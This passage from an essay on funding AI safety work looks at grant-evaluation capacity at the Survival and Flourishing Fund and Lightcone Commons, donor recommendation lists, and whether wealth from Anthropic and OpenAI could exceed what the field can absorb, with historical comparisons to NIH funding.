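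These lists also don't account for several donors acting on the same recommendation. If ten donors each give METR $220,000 to fill its funding gap, it gets $2.2 million. The fund asks anyone who makes a significant gift after reading a list to get in touch, which would let it warn the next donor who asks.

### Nine minutes per application

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Of this, $14 million to $28 million would go through its main round and panels, and the rest through separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Applications for the main round closed on April 22, and the fund expected to announce the results in September. A round takes six to eight months, far longer than a group that is nearly out of money can keep operating. The fund offers speculation grants partly for this reason, and most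 arrive within a month of approval.

The bigger problem is the evaluators' time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the 2026 panel had more than 200 applications and that the fund expected each evaluator to work about 30 hours. That allows about nine minutes per application, with no time left for meetings. He always spends longer than expected, sometimes several times longer, and still felt rushed. Better software helped, but he thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applicants.

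An evaluator can draw a curve in nine minutes that looks as exact as one drawn after a week of interviews. Its few numbers have to reflect much of what a donor would analyze earlier, such as a group's reserves, its expected grants and whether it can hire. An evaluator who skips that work will tend to rely on the size of the request and the reputation of the people making it.

### Lightcone Commons

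Oliver Habryka's team, which helped develop the S-process software, opened a faster version to other funders in summer 2026. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a round every three months, with decisions about two months after the first deadline. Habryka hopes to make the rounds monthly. Some invited grantors can also pay a group immediately and recover the money if the next round supports that group.

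Evaluators on the platform submit the order in which they would fund projects. They might fund one project until another dollar to it would do only as much good as a dollar to a second project, then fund both until a dollar to a third would do as much good, and so on. A funder can rank projects in the same way, or rank evaluators and follow their choices. For the first round, Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to contribute about $5 million.

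When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $6 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000 in total, while another has $2 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the last $50,000 alone. This rule gives a mechanical answer to Ben Hoffman's question of how much a large funder should pay. Under it, a new funder who supports a popular project mostly frees other funders' money for their next choices.

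Evaluators no longer have to look at every application and can stick to subjects they know. Habryka suggests 40 to 50 hours of work at the start and 20 to 30 hours in each later round. Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators, planned to ignore most applications outside his main interests. Specialists should produce better curves, but a group in an unfashionable field may find that no evaluator reads its application closely.

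The fees also give evaluators an incentive to find room for more funding everywhere. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their advice, so someone who directs $3 million earns $60,000. If they persuade a funder to keep the $3 million until better projects appear, they earn nothing. In the 2021 S-process, by contrast, evaluators could assign money to an imaginary applicant called "hold," which returned it to the funders. A flat payment for each round would remove that incentive but give evaluators less reason to do extra work.

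Conflicts of interest also remain. The first evaluators included Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, and Habryka. Funders can see who recommends what and decide whom to trust, but the public can't, because only participants have access to the evaluations and the platform is meant for people who give away at least $100,000 a year. Habryka thinks a funder without a trusted evaluator should spend about ten hours choosing one, or 50 hours choosing projects directly.

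The platform may eventually make evaluators more accountable, because participants in later rounds will be able to read earlier comments on the same groups. They could compare what an evaluator expected a group to do with $500,000 to what the group actually did. The fee pays only for new recommendations, so it wouldn't cover the time this comparison takes.

### Mowshowitz's lists

When Mowshowitz first served as an evaluator in 2021, he could fund everything he thought was good. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, their quality had risen, and nearly every group wanted to grow (Mowshowitz 2024, *The Big Nonprofits Post*). He had far more recommendations than the fund could pay for, and published them so other donors could use them. His second list came out in 2025, and in summer 2026 he said a third would follow soon.

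In his 2025 list, Zvi Mowshowitz labels each group with his confidence that it is a good choice and roughly how much money it needs.

| Funding needed | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None right now | Comfortably funded for the medium term | AI Futures Project |
| Low | Less than about $250,000 could fill the need | |
| Medium | About $250,000 to $2 million could fill it | Balsa Research, his own policy group |
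| High | It could probably make good use of more than $2 million | Lightcone Infrastructure |

Keeping the labels separate prevents the common mistake of assuming that an excellent organization needs more money. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, was among the applications that excited him most in 2024, and he gave it his highest confidence rating. But private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have since given it plenty of money, including a $2 million recommendation in 2025, so it doesn't need a donation this year.

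Mowshowitz's labels are too broad for a more detailed comparison. "High" covers both a group that could use $2.5 million and one that could use $50 million. He noticed that many more groups belonged in that category in 2025, since nearly every group wanted to double its staff, but he kept the same thresholds.

Evaluators have disagreed about how much more money Lightcone could use well. Mowshowitz put its costs at about $3 million a year, partly covered by venue income, and believed it could put more than ten times that amount to excellent use. He suggested paying off its mortgage and buying neighboring buildings. Lightcone was asking for $2 million to $3 million. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker quoted in Lightcone's appeal thought the returns on funding it diminished unusually steeply. Both men knew Lightcone well, but neither published a calculation that would let a donor decide between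 their views.

Mowshowitz discloses that he has a conflict of interest regarding Lightcone. He sits on the board of its former parent organization, publishes on LessWrong, and has long known the people involved. He also put Balsa and his own blog at the top of the list, with a joke about making the rules. Readers can discount his enthusiasm because of the disclosure, but they have to guess by how much.

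His omissions are harder to interpret. He leaves out groups he thinks would use extra money poorly, but also those that asked not to be listed, those he doesn't know, and those he had no time to study. So a donor can't conclude from a group's absence that it has enough money or isn't worth funding. A grantmaker who no longer needed the group's goodwill might be willing to say either.

Some of Mowshowitz's entries in the 2025 list relied on what he had learned in 2024, and he lowered his confidence slightly when he had heard nothing since. Funding labels can go out of date within a year, as the large gifts to MIRI in early 2026 showed. Mowshowitz advises donors to check with a group before making a gift that is large relative to its needs.

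He also thinks donors should rely on what they know personally. A donor who has worked with a talented researcher may spot an opportunity that no large funder has seen, and will know why it is still open. For donors with such contacts, this knowledge addresses Larks's third category better than any public list could.

### Letting a fund decide

Donors without the contacts or time to compare organizations themselves can give to a pooled fund, whose managers choose the grants. Longview Philanthropy, which also advises large donors, runs one called the Emerging Challenges Fund. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $690 each. For a gift that size, even an hour spent reading a group's tax return is hard to justify. Longview's staff can ask for current budgets, find out what other funders plan to do, and make an urgent grant within days.

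The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund offer a similar service. Caleb Parikh runs both funds and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Each fund planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, so a donor to either fund may be helping to pay for a project that Tallinn and Moskovitz also want to support.

Mowshowitz thought funds that pass money on to others were a poor choice for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which already had a panel to select projects. He considered them reasonable for small donors who didn't want to do much research, but warned against handing too many decisions to large institutions, partly because the money can end up serving the institution's priorities.

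A pooled fund has its own room for more funding. If its managers already have enough money for every good project they know of, another $1,000 will stay in the bank or pay for a weaker project. Donors can ask how much the fund holds, how quickly it spent last year's donations, and which project it most recently turned down for lack of money.

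## Is AI safety short of money, or short of places to put it?

Like a pooled fund, a whole field can have more money than it can spend well. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time. Its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of their stock, so AI safety groups may soon have far more money than today's funders provide. A donor reading an appeal this December has to consider whether money will still be short in two years.

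### What funders give now

AI safety funders gave about $550 million in 2025, an estimate based mostly on a public tally from mid-2026. The tally also includes a forecast of about $1.8 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | No stated basis, and probably too high |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
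| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess at AI safety's share of $1 billion |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million | $30 million | The middle of its announced range for all causes |
| Others | About $30 million | About $60 million | Various |

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is hard to reconcile with what its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year, and according to TNW roughly half of that is for GiveWell's recommended charities. The other $1 billion has to cover farm animal welfare, housing policy and scientific research as well as AI safety. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed a little over $1 billion in total in 2025. Its public AI safety grants came to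 about $400 million, which left roughly $600 million for everything else, including GiveWell's charities. If the causes other than AI safety and GiveWell's charities take $300 million to $500 million this year, AI safety gets $500 million to $700 million.

That estimate could be too low. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says that by November 30 Coefficient had made only $373.4 million of this year's grants on GiveWell's advice. If the $2 billion counts only grants already made, other causes may have received more than $1 billion. An earlier forecast, reported secondhand by BusinessDay, was that Coefficient's grantmaking would grow by half in 2026, to about $1.5 billion. Coefficient then planned to give only $175 million to GiveWell's charities, which would have left about $1.3 billion for other causes. The tally's $1 billion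 for AI safety is therefore possible, but it is more plausible as an upper limit.

With the lower figure for Coefficient, the field's total for 2026 is $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion. Several other entries are also rough. Longview's website showed its total giving rising from $89 million to $266 million in six months, and one large gift could account for much of the increase. But even $1.3 billion is more than twice what the field received in 2025.

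### Promised shares

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on November 18, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In October, an estimate based on the latest private share price had put the same pledges at nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The increase came from the higher share price, as the founders pledged nothing more in between.

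| Source | Value on paper | When money could move | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledges | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, fully by November 2027 | Not binding, with recipients undecided |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares | About $23 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Donor-advised funds have no deadline for paying out |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | About $53 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | The same |
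| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | No timetable yet | No lobbying or political giving |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | $130 billion to $220 billion | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 | AI safety is one of several causes |

Most of the details about Anthropic come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), whose title comes from the company's description of the founders' pledges. The employee figures are TechCrunch's estimates at $95 a share. The stock closed at $87.64 on November 23, and none of these shares can be used to pay researchers this winter.

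Much of this money may never go to AI safety groups. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic will continue its AI safety research in-house and may use the Public Benefit Fund to address AI's effects on jobs. The OpenAI Foundation also funds medical research and community programs. Olson put the foundation's stake in OpenAI at $130 billion, which implies a $500 billion valuation. At a more recent valuation of about $850 billion, the stake is worth about $220 billion.

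The speed of giving matters as much as the value of the shares. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff held about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending 10% of that a year would amount to $37 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich objected that in earlier booms the wealthy gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. If a tenth of the money given went to AI safety, the field would get $3.7 billion a year at the 10% rate, but only $370 million to $560 million at Reich's rates, which is at most about what it received in 2025.

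Berger, the other speaker at that event, thought 10% was not a crazy assumption, though he stressed how uncertain it was. He was also less worried than Reich about donor-advised funds, which on average pay out 15% to 20% of their assets each year. Reich replied that individual funds can differ greatly from the average, since some donors empty theirs within a few years and others leave the money there for a lifetime. Anthropic's staff are mostly young and busy, so many could easily put off choosing recipients.

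### A model with $6 billion too much

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modeled how much of this wealth might reach AI safety and how much the field could use. The calculation starts with the Anthropic founders' pledged shares, valued at $78.3 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake, valued at $221.5 billion. It then estimates how much the owners can turn into cash, how much they pay out each year, and what share goes to AI safety in a strict sense:

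annual funding = assets × share available as cash × yearly payout rate × share for AI safety

In the middle scenario, annual funding is $0.41 billion in 2027. It jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the founders' and the foundation's money both become available, and stays near that level until 2035. About 4.7% of the founders' pool and 1.4% of the foundation's reaches AI safety each year, so the founders supply more than half of the money even though their pool is much smaller.

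Chuzeville then compares this with the amount that the field could spend responsibly, given how many skilled people it has. In 2028 that amount is $0.92 billion, which leaves $5.92 billion unused. The unused money adds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032. The field can absorb the full amount in 2033, and by 2035 it could use more than twice as much as it gets. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast.

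Some of the model's inputs are already out of date, but updating them barely changes the total. At Anthropic's offer price, the founders' part would rise from $3.68 billion a year to $5.26 billion. With Olson's lower value for OpenAI, the foundation's part would fall from $3.17 billion to $1.86 billion, bringing the two to $7.1 billion together. The omission of Anthropic's employees is more serious, because their pledged shares and the company match are worth about as much as the founders' pool in the model. Some of their money could arrive in 2027, before the big jump.

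The model's starting point is also too low. Its figure for AI safety funding in 2025 is $0.22 billion, but the funders above gave about $0.55 billion, and Coefficient's public grants alone were nearly twice the model's figure. A stricter definition of AI safety could explain part of the difference, but it would have to be very strict, and the 2028 forecast should then use the same definition.

Funders also expect to spend at least $1.3 billion in 2026, well above the model's limit of $0.92 billion for responsible spending in 2028. Either they are already spending more than the field can use well, or the model underestimates how much it can use. The second seems more likely, although some of this year's grants will pay for work over several years.

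In a simplified version of Chuzeville's model, capacity starts at $0.92 billion in 2028 and grows by 50% a year, while funding stays at $6.84 billion a year. Capacity catches up with annual funding in 2033, as in the original model, but the backlog is slightly larger, at $22 billion.

| Change to the simplified version | Year the field catches up | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2033 | $22 billion |
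| Capacity starts 2.5 times higher, in line with the 2025 totals | 2031 | $10 billion |
| Half as much money arrives | 2032 | $6 billion |
| Capacity doubles every year | 2031 | $14 billion |
| Capacity grows by 25% a year | 2037 | $38 billion |

Halving the money brings the date forward by one year, but halving the growth rate delays it by four. The date therefore depends mainly on how fast the field can add people who do good work, which nobody has measured. The amount of money has a much larger effect on the backlog than on the date.

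### When research budgets jump

Governments have run into the same problem with science. Most research money pays salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist, so a sudden increase in funding partly goes to higher pay for existing scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee (1998) used US survey data on earnings to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defense-related specialties such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. Private companies had to match the higher pay, so public money also displaced some of their research.

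For example, if the AI safety field had 1,000 researchers who cost $300,000 each, its budget would be $300 million. Suppose donors doubled that to $600 million, and groups competing for the same people drove the cost per researcher up to $400,000. The field would then have 1,500 researchers. The extra $300 million would have added 500 researchers, or one for every $600,000, which is half as many as the old average cost suggests.

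The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, went through a sharper version. Congress roughly doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then stopped increasing it. Universities had hired researchers and built laboratories expecting more. About three in ten applications for research grants succeeded during the doubling, but by 2006 only about two in ten did.

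Michael Teitelbaum (2008), in *Structural Disequilibria in Biomedical Research*, argued that more funding created more demand for funding, because grants paid for graduate students and junior researchers who applied for grants of their own a few years later. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, concluded that the rapid rise in funding and its sudden stop had done a lot of harm, much of it to young scientists. They recommended steadier increases.

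AI safety may be able to grow faster than biology did. A good software engineer can learn the field in months, AI companies employ many people with the right skills, and groups can spend money on computing. Philanthropy is also a small part of the market for AI researchers, so its effect on their pay may be modest. But the shortage of senior people, which already limits hiring at individual groups, closely resembles the shortage of scientists that Goolsbee described.

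Funding for AI safety is at least as likely to stop suddenly as NIH funding was. When FTX's founders began giving to AI safety, some people left their jobs to start new projects, and within a year the money was gone. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people about the chance that the leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value within two years. One respondent said that Claude had estimated 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. If shares fell to 80% below the offer price, the founders' pledges would be worth about $22 billion. Chen suspected that existing funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were also heavily invested in AI, in which case their funds would shrink at the same time.

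### Money that arrives too late

A field can be short of money in 2026 even if it will have too much in 2028, because some work takes years to produce results. An organization that wants to advise legislators in 2028 may need two years to earn their trust, and a new research program needs time to train people before they produce anything useful. Donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years have another reason to give soon. If they are right, the largest gifts could come after the most important decisions.

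Coefficient Giving has used similar reasoning to justify spending faster on global health, where it has committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028. Reid explains that Coefficient expects other funders to arrive soon, so it wants to fund the best opportunities now, while each dollar still saves more lives. Charities also need early money to make bigger plans and hire staff before they can absorb larger sums. Both points apply to AI safety, perhaps more strongly, because its groups are smaller and each new manager expands their capacity more.

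Small new projects often can't wait for a funder's usual process. Funders can take three to six months to answer a good proposal, and an applicant with no savings may accept another job in that time. An individual donor may be able to judge a project personally and send $50,000 within a week, which a billion-dollar foundation can't easily do.

Some work will also go without the new money. Private foundations can't pay for election campaigns and face tight limits on lobbying. A group that tests OpenAI's models would damage its independence by taking money from the OpenAI Foundation, and a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI may not appeal to people whose wealth comes from Anthropic. Because these limits depend on where the money comes from, such work could remain underfunded however rich the field becomes.

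Not all political work is short of funds, though. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, described AI safety's political action committees, which raise money for elections, as a major funding force in the midterms. Leading the Future, their main opponent, had started with more than $100 million from the technology industry but reported no new donations in the third quarter. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, according to Canelakes. Lobbying groups are short of money for specific activities, so a donor should ask which ones a group can't pay for.

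### Too few projects, or too few people to read about them?

When a funder says it can't find enough good projects, it may not have looked at all of them. Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $140 million in grants in 2025 and ended the year with three grant investigators, or about $47 million per investigator. Estimates from around that time put the number of people doing serious AI safety grantmaking worldwide at 30 to 60.

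Even those few grantmakers spend only part of their time on applications. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* lists other duties, including advising existing grantees, writing strategy memos, making introductions and training other grantmakers. It also says that a new grantmaker can sometimes do the most good by being the first person to look seriously at a vaguely promising idea. In such cases the project already existed, but no funder had counted it as an opportunity.

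Evidence from Coefficient suggests that a shortage of grantmakers has limited AI safety funding. Over about a year, its technical team tripled and its annual grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. By its own staff's account, the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. If the team had been running out of good projects, the additional grants should have been worse. A former grantmaker there also recalled promising proposals waiting too long, or being rejected, because nobody had time to evaluate them.

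The comparison has weaknesses. Coefficient's staff were assessing their own work, and many of the projects had not finished. Coefficient probably hired more grantmakers because it could see more to fund, in which case the supply of projects was growing anyway. It also offered $40 million in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Such a call may prompt new projects as well as reveal existing ones.

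Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient, agreed that the lack of grantmakers had held the team back. But he said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to fund. Coefficient has since started *Project Tailwind* to find founders for problems that it says nobody owns, which suggests that it lacks projects to fund as well as staff to review applications.

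Any shortage of grant evaluators may already be easing. By mid-2026 the main funders had roughly 110 staff working on AI safety, about 70 of them at Coefficient, though many don't evaluate grants. The OpenAI Foundation had only two staff to handle an expected $250 million. If grantmakers lack time to read proposals, hiring more of them or using a platform like Lightcone Commons will help within months. A lack of founders and research managers will take years to fix, and hiring evaluators away from research groups could make it worse.

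Funders can also save reading time by paying for results. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to manufacturers that could supply poor countries with a pneumonia vaccine meeting set standards. They didn't have to predict which company would succeed. An AI safety funder could make a similar promise for a tool that monitors AI agents, if it could specify a test the tool must pass. This wouldn't work for research whose value is hard to define beforehand. A small group would also still need someone to pay its salaries until it won the money.

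This mainly helps donors judge what it means when a large funder hasn't given a group a grant. Neel Nanda's warning about rejected groups applies only if a grantmaker studied the application. If nobody read it, the lack of a grant is almost no evidence about the group's quality. The group can usually tell a donor whether the funder held a call, asked questions or sent only a form letter.

### A bridge to later money

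Suppose a group spends $150,000 a month and has $600,000, enough to last until the end of March 2027. It wants two years of reserves, or $3.6 million, so it states a gap of $3 million. Its donors expect Anthropic's employees to start making grants in this area by the end of 2027. To get that far the group needs nine more months of spending:

9 × $150,000 = $1.35 million

The other $1.65 million would mostly pay for 2028, when money may be much easier to find. A donor could reasonably treat the first part as urgent and the second as insurance. If the new donors take six months longer than expected, the bridge costs $2.25 million, so the estimate needs some margin.

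The same inflow makes a gift less useful to a group that already has cash for 2027 and is asking for a longer runway. Dalton and Cotton-Barratt point out that a surplus frees later donors to give elsewhere. In this case it would free their money in 2028, when the field needs it least, and that helps much less if those donors already have billions of dollars they can't place.

By contrast, a gift that helps a group absorb more money is more valuable if new money later arrives. GiveDirectly has spent this year preparing for larger donations. Pollard reports that it secured investments to build a supply chain for the phones its recipients need to get their payments. An AI safety group could prepare by hiring a research manager in early 2027. If the new money never arrived, the group would still have the manager, but it would also have a larger payroll and the same donors.

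Bridge funding also makes sense only if other money is likely to follow it. Before relying on the new donors, a group should be able to explain why they would fund it, especially if it campaigns against the companies that made them rich. If it can't, its funding gap in 2028 will probably be much the same as today.
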